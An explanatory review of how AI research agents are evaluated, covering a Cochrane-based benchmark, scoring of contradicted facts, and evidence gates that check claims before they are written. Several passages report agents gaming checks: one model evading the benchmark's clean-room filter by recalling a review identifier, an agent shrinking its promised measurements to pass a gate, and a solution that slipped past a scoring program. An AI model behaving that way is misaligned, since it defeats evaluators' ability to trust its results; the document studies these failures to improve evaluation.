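In medicine, evaluators can compare an agent's conclusion with that of a systematic review, in which experts collect the studies on a question, judge their quality and reach an overall conclusion. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) presents SciConBench, a benchmark built from the reviews of Cochrane, an international organization that specializes in them. A model turns each review's objectives into a question, and the review's conclusions serve as the reference answer. The benchmark had 9,214 questions by October 2026.

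An agent with web access could look up the review. Jung and colleagues therefore run agents in a "clean room", which removes search results that come from Cochrane or were published after the review, and blocks pages that mention Cochrane. The filter needs maintenance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got past it by recalling a review's identifier from training and requesting the article from a medical database. The team then blocked that method.

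A series of models splits both conclusions into atomic facts. A judge model compares each of the agent's facts with the review's abstract and plain-language summary and labels it supported, contradicted or not supported. If n is the number of the agent's facts, S the number supported and C the number contradicted, then

precision = (S / n) × (1 − C / n).

Recall is the share of facts in the Cochrane conclusion that the agent's conclusion covers, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose an agent states 20 facts and covers three of the ten facts in the Cochrane conclusion. The review supports nine of the agent's facts and contradicts one. The agent's precision is 0.45 × 0.95, or 0.43, its recall is 0.30, and its F1 is 0.35.

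That is close to the best result in the main experiment, which used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended.

| System in the clean room | Precision | Recall | F1 | Conclusions with a contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 | 73.1% |
| o4-mini-deep-research | 0.467 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.300 | 80.6% |
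| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.350 | 0.329 | 0.297 | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.294 | 0.206 | 0.194 | 61.2% |
| DR Tulu, an open research agent | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.145 | 44.8% |

Depending on the system and whether the clean room was used, 44.8% to 84.0% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. DR Tulu, the weakest system by F1, had the lowest share because its conclusions were short. They averaged about 16 facts, of which 5.3% were contradicted. GPT-5.1's conclusions had a slightly lower rate of contradicted facts, 4.5%, but they averaged 53 facts and so were more likely to contain at least one contradiction.

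Web search barely helped in the clean room. GPT-5.1's F1 fell from 0.332 without tools to 0.300 with them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0.291 to 0.297. Without the clean room, o3-deep-research reached 0.508, so a large part of its apparent skill came from finding the review or material based on it. Jung and colleagues also read 20 agent logs and found synthesis failures in 18, such as overstating evidence described in the source as very uncertain. Only six had problems finding or choosing sources.

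Consumer products did not do much better, even though they could access the Cochrane reviews. Google's AI Overview contradicted the review in 56.3% of its conclusions and Google's AI Mode in 59.0%. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, did so in 50.8%, though its F1 of 0.522 was higher than that of any system in the main experiment.

Newer models have made some progress. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol reached a clean-room F1 of 0.411 on 185 reviews, and six other recent models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 covered the most reference facts (recall 0.481) but had the lowest precision (0.264). The earlier score of 0.337 came from a different set of reviews, so the improvement is approximate. The project's dashboard, SciConBench (2026), addresses this by testing new models on a fixed core set as well as on recent reviews.

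The low precision scores look worse than they are, because the judge saw only the abstract and summary of each review. Of the facts that o3-deep-research stated in the clean room, 45% were supported, 49% were not supported, and 6% were contradicted. A fact that was not supported may still be true and may even appear in the full review. The review authors' own conclusions scored 0.95 when Jung and colleagues submitted them as answers. This confirms that the scoring loses little when an answer matches the reference, but it doesn't show that a second team of experts would score near 0.95.

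Contradictions are stronger evidence of error, but the share of conclusions with at least one is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marked 2% of facts as contradicted, and its mistakes were independent, about two thirds of conclusions with 53 facts would have at least one false contradiction. Two doctors who labeled facts for precision agreed on only 69% of them, so the judge probably makes some mistakes of this kind.

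Comparison with expert work is even harder for questions that aren't about treatment effects. *Qualitative* syntheses combine findings such as interview themes, which can't be averaged. *On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (2025) reports that directly comparing a manual synthesis with a model-assisted one was not always straightforward or especially informative. Where a reference review exists, tracking individual articles through each stage can show where the failure occurred. *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark based on published meta-analyses, does this for search, selection and synthesis. It scores search and selection separately because an article can be on the right topic but not meet the review's criteria for patients or study designs.

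### Scoring interpretations separately

A single accuracy rate for a report can hide weak conclusions among many correct details. Mitchener and colleagues avoided this when they evaluated Kosmos, the assistant that links every statement to a publication or a notebook of code. They took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by origin. Expert scientists then judged whether each was accurate. The published percentages imply these counts:

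| Origin of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The overall figure of 79.4% is a poor guide to the interpretations, which make up less than a fifth of the sample but are probably what a reader will remember. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also noted that Kosmos made claims that were too strong.

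Some of the gap could come from mistakes in the underlying statements. The analysis and literature statements were about 84% accurate combined. If an interpretation depended on three such statements and failed whenever any of them was wrong, it would be right only about 60% of the time, even with perfect reasoning. Interpretations also leave more room for experts to disagree. With only 19 interpretations from three reports, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. The study comes from the system's developers, who had little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

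*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) more directly separates extracting evidence from judging it. It had models assess risk of bias, meaning how likely a trial's design is to have distorted its results. Even when they had extracted the relevant evidence almost perfectly, strong models such as GPT-5.1 reached the wrong conclusion in about 26% of cases, so extraction errors can't explain most of those failures.

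### Changing the evidence

An evaluator can also test a synthesis by altering its inputs. If a system reads only the two small sleeping pill trials, it should report a benefit. If the evaluator adds the five large trials, the reported benefit should nearly disappear. If the evaluator then shuffles the order of the seven trials, the conclusion should stay the same. The evaluator only needs to know how the conclusion should change, if at all, so no expert has to write a reference answer.

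DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, ran such tests on film reviews and clinical trials. For films, the summary's tone should match the share of positive reviews. They measured the match with R², the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. On the original sets of reviews, GPT-4's summaries scored 0.81 and summaries written by people scored 0.70.

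They then took films with mixed reviews and deleted 10%, 20% and so on up to all of the positive reviews, and did the same with the negative ones. GPT-4's R² dropped to 0.46. The tone of most models' syntheses changed only after a large change in the balance of reviews, yet shuffling the same reviews could also change it. GPT-4 was less affected by order than most.

The drop may mean that GPT-4 relied partly on memory. Its instructions named the film, so it could have known the film's reputation without weighing the reviews. DeYoung and colleagues suggest memorization as a possible explanation, along with the loss of the most strongly worded reviews.

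The medical tests are harder to interpret. The team took 139 systematic reviews with conflicting trials and removed trials so that the pooled result should switch between a significant effect and none. GPT-4's accuracy was 53%, compared with 64% on unaltered reviews. But an automatic classifier labelled each summary's conclusion, and its labels matched the statistical result for only 68.6% of the summaries written by people. Always answering "no effect" would have been right for the roughly two thirds of reviews that had found no significant effect.

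DeYoung and colleagues also tried to improve the results by having each model write several summaries and keeping the one whose tone best matched the estimated balance of the reviews. This raised R² from 0.61 to 0.75 for one of the smaller models. The method needs a separate estimate of the right answer, which is easy to get for film reviews but much harder for a disputed medical question.

These models are now old, but later work has kept the approach. Xiao and colleagues' experiment with document order adapts it to agents that choose what to read next. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gives models counterfactual medical evidence, which makes it easier to tell whether an answer comes from reading or from memory. In one setup, the model reads article summaries one at a time and updates its answer only if the new one adds, contradicts or clarifies something. The model must finish with "higher",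 "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain", so the evaluator doesn't need a classifier to interpret the answer. One difficulty with counterfactual evidence is that a model may be showing good judgment when it refuses to follow invented studies that favor a dangerous treatment.

A system can also pass a sensitivity test with a bad method. A system that uses vote counting would respond to the five added sleeping pill trials and not to their order, but it would give a trial of 50 people the same weight as one of 400.

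### Conclusions broader than their sources

Overgeneralization is easier to measure because the evaluator can compare a summary with a single source. Peters and Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries by ten models and recorded whether each summary and its source contained a broad conclusion.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts had one in 65 cases after a plain request and in 80 cases after an instruction to avoid inaccuracies. Across models, the accuracy instruction made broad conclusions more likely. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and instruction, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Lowering the temperature setting, which controls randomness in the output, reduced overgeneralization considerably.

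The measure uses the source's wording as the standard, so it doesn't show whether a broader conclusion was justified. Changing "the drug reduced relapses" to "the drug reduces relapses" counts as a generalization even if many other trials agree. The "nearly five times" figure in the comparison with expert-written summaries is a ratio of odds, which is considerably larger than the ratio of percentages when broad conclusions are common.

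### Do better-supported reports get better ratings?

None of these studies reports a correlation between faithfulness scores and expert ratings of synthesis for the same reports. Al Kalbani and colleagues come closest, as their experts found the same syntheses accurate but lacking in insight. However, they compared only three tools, and an expert's judgment that a synthesis is accurate doesn't show that its citations support it. Patel and colleagues' benchmark scores both support and coverage, but does so automatically, and many of its 14 systems share a model or a design. SciConBench compares agents' conclusions with expert work but doesn't score their citations. Goo and colleagues found that support verdicts did not track correct conclusions, but a correct conclusion is only part of a good synthesis.

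A proper test would have people check the citations in a set of reports while several other experts, without seeing the results, rated each report as a synthesis. The test would need about 85 reports to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3 between the two scores. The reports should answer questions of similar difficulty, because easy questions could raise both scores and create a correlation that has little to do with the quality of the writing.

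## Systems that require evidence before a claim is written

The checks described so far examine finished reports. Some research systems instead let a claim into the report only after testing its evidence. This is called an evidence gate. The teams that built these gates mostly report fewer unsupported claims. Whether the reports are also better depends on what the gate accepts as evidence and what the system does with rejected claims.

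### How an evidence gate works

In most of these systems, the writing model attaches evidence to each claim, such as a source passage or a line in the run record. A separate check then compares the claim with the evidence. If the claim fails, the system rewords it, flags it or drops it.

The check can be a program, a model or both. EvoMap's *AutoResearch* (2026) assigns it to an agent that sees the plan and the results but not the reasoning of the agent that produced them, which makes it less likely to repeat that agent's mistakes. A check on citations could use a score threshold like the conformal one from Goo and colleagues. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) applies the evidence requirement to coding agents' claims that software is "tested" or "ready to merge".

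*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more elaborate systems for requiring evidence before a claim is written. Its Chain-of-Evidence rule requires every claim to trace through recorded steps to a source. For example, a reported number must lead to a recorded output, and a method description must lead to the code.

Take the invented paper on image classifiers. The log gives an accuracy of 81.2% without the filtering step and 84.6% with it, and shows that filtering lowered accuracy on night photographs. The agent wants to write "Filtering raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.4% and helps on every type of image." ScientistOne would handle the sentence roughly like this:

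1. The writer drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to its evidence, here the lines of the log with the two accuracies.
2. A program follows the tags. It confirms that the log exists and finds that the paper's main score, 86.4%, differs from the recorded 84.6%.
3. A model looks for problems that the program can't detect, such as overclaims and contradictions. It notices the result for night photographs.
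4. The system rewrites the claim as "Filtering raised overall accuracy from 81.2% to 84.6% but lowered it on night photographs." It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it finds no more problems or stops making progress.
5. The system writes the paper from the outline and checks every claim again, because rewording can introduce new errors. It rewrites or removes the sentences that fail.

If the agent had also claimed to have inspected 50 misclassified images, the gate would find no record of the inspection and should drop the sentence. At the end, the system strips the tags from the paper, so readers also need the system's records to trace a claim.

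*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's announcement of the system, splits the rule into two requirements. Every claim must have a recorded chain of evidence, and the chain must support the claim. A program can easily check that a chain exists, but deciding whether it supports the claim is as hard for a gate as for any other verifier.

### The Chain-of-Evidence audit

Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers, 15 each from ScientistOne and four other systems. All five systems used the same language model and worked on the same five optimization problems from computer systems research. The researchers reran the code to check each paper's score, looked up every reference in scholarly databases, and used judge models to compare the method section with the code.

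| System | Score reproduced | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 (9%) | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 (21%) | 5 of 15 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 (2%) | 3 of 15 |

*Scientist One*, an abstract on Google's research site, reports a different version of the audit, with 60 papers from four systems. Between 4% and 25% of the baselines' citations were invented, compared with none of ScientistOne's 830. The method matched the code in seven of ScientistOne's 15 papers (47%) and in at most two of 15 for any baseline. ScientistOne leads in both versions, but its rate of matching method to code is 93% in the other, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

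The figure of 830 probably includes references that the papers never use. ScientistOne's 15 papers each list about 55 references, roughly 830 in total, but each cites only about 18 of them in the text. Unused references don't change a count of zero invented references, but a system that did invent some could lower its rate by padding its bibliography with real ones.

A system can avoid inventing references without requiring evidence before each claim is written. AI Scientist v2 also had no invented references, and Meng and colleagues credit both results to taking references from a database instead of the model's memory. The audit checks only that a reference exists, so it would pass a real paper even if the paper doesn't contain the claim it is cited for.

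Some errors also got past ScientistOne's gate. One paper it generated described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a language model to guide its search, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. Meng and Pfister mention such solvers as an example of what baseline systems invent, but the ScientistOne paper attributes this case to ScientistOne itself.

The audit also checked for solutions that broke the task's rules and recorded none for ScientistOne, but it counted only violations that a majority of the five judge models flagged. Meng and colleagues disclose that one ScientistOne solution rearranged data in a way the scoring program failed to detect, and only one judge flagged it.

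The developers ran the comparison themselves and had to adapt the other systems to the tasks. AI Scientist v2 fit so poorly that they advise leaving it out when comparing how well methods match code.

### Records that exist but don't establish the claim

In *ResearchLoop*, Xia and Wang (2026) built a system that keeps a ledger of claims and admits each one only when the required evidence is present. They tested it on 16 analysis tasks from software engineering, with three runs per task. The rate of unsupported claims was 8.43 percentage points (63%) lower than with an ordinary prompt, which implies a fall from about 13% to 5%. With only 16 tasks, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Removing only the evidence gate raised the rate by 5.4 points, but an earlier experiment with 225 runs had found no effect from the gate.

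The script that produced these rates counts a sentence as supported if it refers to a file, table, metric or computation in the agent's workspace, and as unsupported if it has no such reference or names a file that doesn't exist. "Response times fell by 40% (latency.csv)" would pass even if the file showed them rising. An agent could achieve the whole improvement just by adding a file name to eight or nine of every 100 sentences.

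The gate can also pass a claim that the evidence doesn't support. One published example is the gate for the claim that ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims. It requires run records, a fixed baseline and a file of audit labels, but checks only that they exist. They would also exist if the study had found an increase in unsupported claims. Xia and Wang limit their conclusion to what the script measures, and warn that gates can turn into paperwork if they reward the amount of documentation.

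Chen's (2025) *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* presents a system that relies on similar checks. Before an experiment, three agents review a contract that lists the files and measurements the experiment must produce. Afterwards, a program queries MLflow, a tool for recording machine-learning runs, to confirm that the run finished and saved the required files. The program checks measurement values only if the contract requires it.

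*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) criticizes EviBound on the grounds that a run can finish and save every file but still be wrong. In one example from the paper's own experiments, a script ended normally even though it had divided the errors in each segment of the data by the size of the whole dataset, which corrupted all the reported error figures.

The evidence can also be a real result from the wrong experiment. One AI Scientist v2 paper in the Chain-of-Evidence audit reported a score of 25.39, although its submitted solution scored 22.79. The higher score came from a side experiment, so a gate that only searched the records for the number would have accepted it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most unsupported numbers in their sample were of this kind.

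ScientistOne's number check is stricter because it compares each number with the log line that the writer tagged, but it accepts differences of up to 5%. The 86.4% in the classifier example is about 2% higher than the logged 84.6%, so it would pass this check. The separate comparison of the main score catches the error, but a secondary result might not get that extra check.

### A gate that grades itself

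Chen tested EviBound on eight tasks, with one run for each version of the system. The "hallucination rate" was 100% with no gate, 25% with only the gate after the experiment, and 0% with both gates. The version without a gate didn't have to record its work in MLflow. It claimed to have completed all eight tasks but left no verifiable evidence for any of them. Its 100% rate therefore measures missing records, and it may have done some of the work.

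The 25% rate doesn't fit the paper's definition, which counts a task only if the system marks it as verified and the evidence is missing. The later check rejected both tasks in question, so neither false claim would have reached the report. By that definition, the rate should be 0% with one gate as well as with two.

EviBound's 0% was also guaranteed in advance, because the system marks a task as verified only if MLflow contains the required records, and the evaluation then queries MLflow for the same records. Yang and colleagues make the general point that if "leakage" means a defect that the checker flagged but the system failed to block, any system that blocks everything its checker flags has a leakage rate of zero, however many good reports it blocks.

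The individual task outcomes are more informative than the rate. With both gates, the agents completed and verified seven tasks, compared with five or six with one gate (the paper's tables disagree). They gained two tasks and lost one, which the first gate blocked because its contract contained a placeholder. In one of the two they gained, the agent had promised eight measurements, but its code recorded only five. The gate rejected the contract. The agent then lowered its promise to match the five measurements instead of recording the other three, and the task passed.

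A similar problem affects one of ScientistOne's results. Its verifier passed 627 of the 639 numerical claims in its papers, or 98.1%. Meng and colleagues inspected the 12 failures and found only two to four real mismatches, which suggests a rate of about 99%. But this could not reveal errors among the 627 claims that passed, which are the errors a reader would encounter. The separate audit is better evidence because it applies the same tests to every system.

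### How the rate can fall while findings disappear

Gates also reject good work. VeriLoop first runs ordinary programs that search the logs for reported numbers and scan the code for warning signs such as hardcoded results. A separate model then reads the files. Yang and colleagues tested these checks on 16 sets of code, logs and reports, seven defective and nine clean.

| Check | Defective sets blocked | Clean sets passed |
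|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 5 of 7 | 7 of 9 |
| Codex only | 7 of 7 | 9 of 9 |
| Both, blocking if either objects | 7 of 7 | 7 of 9 |

The programs blocked one clean report because it contained a confidence interval that the agent had calculated from logged counts, although the report explained the calculation. They blocked another because it described a result as "1.4598 percentage points below" the comparison, while the log had −1.4598. One of their five correct blocks was luck. That report gave a wrong sales total, but the programs flagged 28 other numbers that the agent had only converted to different units, and they would have blocked the report even if the total had been right.

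In this sample, adding the programs to Codex caught no further defects and led to two good reports being rejected. The programs are still useful because they cost almost nothing to run and can stop some bad reports before anyone pays for a model to read them. Yang and colleagues recommend blocking reports for problems in the code, but passing warnings about numbers to the model as information.

The test is small, and the team had planted five of the seven defects and seen all 16 sets before finalizing the programs. A later test used 21 new scenarios, each designed to tempt an agent into misconduct. The agent completed 18 and avoided misconduct in all of them, so the test could not measure how many defects the programs would catch. The programs raised false alarms on two of the 18 reports.

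The unsupported claim rate is a poor measure of such losses, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent drafts 100 claims, 80 supported and 20 unsupported, and two gates filter the same draft.

| | Claims printed | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported rate | Supported claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| Gate A | 80 | 72 | 8 | 10% | 8 |
| Gate B | 30 | 27 | 3 | 10% | 53 |

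Both gates halve the rate of unsupported claims. Gate A removes 12 unsupported claims and eight supported ones, a trade-off many readers would accept. Gate B removes 17 unsupported claims but also two thirds of the correct findings.

The rates are equal because a gate changes the ratio of unsupported to supported claims by a single factor:

ratio after the gate = ratio before the gate × (1 − specificity) / recall.

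Gate A has a specificity of 60% and a recall of 90%, so the factor is 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.44. Gate B has a specificity of 85% and a recall of about 34%, and 0.15 / 0.34 is also 0.44. The two rates alone would not be enough to tell the gates apart. If each gate were used to score its own output, the measured rate of unsupported claims would be 0% for both, because every printed claim had already passed.

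The claims these systems block may also be the most valuable ones. A system that required a single supporting passage for every claim would block the overall conclusion drawn from the seven sleeping pill trials, because no single passage supports it.

Hedging can lower the rate of unsupported claims without removing any claims. If an agent changes "The drug cut relapses by 30%" to "The drug may affect relapses", almost any relevant study will support the new sentence. Meng and Pfister write that their system restates overreaching claims conservatively instead of removing them. That is the right response when the evidence is weak, as with the night photographs. But when the verifier has missed good evidence, restating the claim makes a useful finding vague, and a count of printed claims would not show the loss.

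Meng and colleagues found that their verifier, which is better at checking numbers, sometimes missed exaggerated descriptions such as "near-optimal". This kind of verifier may therefore encourage a writer to replace a checkable number with an impressive adjective.

### What a fair comparison must report

A fair comparison needs the number of claims each system wrote and the number it withheld or weakened. Xia and Wang publish claim counts for each version of their system and note that the full version produced fewer claims than the ordinary prompts did. They treat this reduction as a quality filter. To test that interpretation, people would have to judge a sample of the withheld claims as well as the written ones. If most of the withheld claims were supported, the gate would resemble Gate B.

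The verifier that scores the reports should also be independent of the gate. *ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this than most. ProCARE analyzes patient records and attaches a certificate to each claim, linking it to results, code or stated assumptions. It removes claims that fail or rewrites them as limitations. In the evaluation, a checker compared every system's claims with its executed results, without accepting ProCARE's certificates as proof. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the checker relies on some of the same assumptions about the data as ProCARE.

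On 36 tasks using records of liver cancer patients, 6% of ProCARE's claims were unsupported, compared with 14% for Codex and 16% for Claude Code. Without certificates, ProCARE's rate was 26%.

Fan and colleagues also gave simpler systems some of the help that ProCARE gets. A basic agent's rate fell from 24% to 13% when it received a summary of the data, templates, feedback on errors and three chances to make repairs. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 27% when it worked directly from the task and 11% when it also had to list the evidence for each claim, with no gate to reject any. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model look for evidence, even without a gate. ProCARE's reports averaged 6.4 claims, but the main results don't give this figure for the other systems, so it is unclear whether ProCARE also made fewer claims.

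A comparison should also measure whether the reports are useful. Meng and colleagues had an automated reviewer grade the papers from their audit. ScientistOne's papers averaged 4.5 out of 10 and the best baseline's averaged 3.4, so the gate did not seem to make the papers worse. But ScientistOne's three papers on one problem scored 1, 3 and 8, and the reviewer used the same language model that wrote all the papers.

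Xia and Wang report a more objective result from 50 steps of scientific programming problems with official tests. An agent's code passed seven of the tests when it worked normally and 24 when it followed the ResearchLoop protocol, while its unsupported claim rate fell from 9.1% to 2.6%. An agent can't pass such tests by writing fewer claims or hedging them. But Xia and Wang ran each version only once, and working code doesn't guarantee an informative report.

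Evaluators could score written reports by nugget coverage, counting only the key facts that have adequate evidence. Suppose ten of the 80 supported claims in the invented draft state such facts, and each gate excludes them at the same rate as other supported claims. Gate A's report would contain nine of the ten and Gate B's only three or four, although both reports have an unsupported claim rate of 10%.
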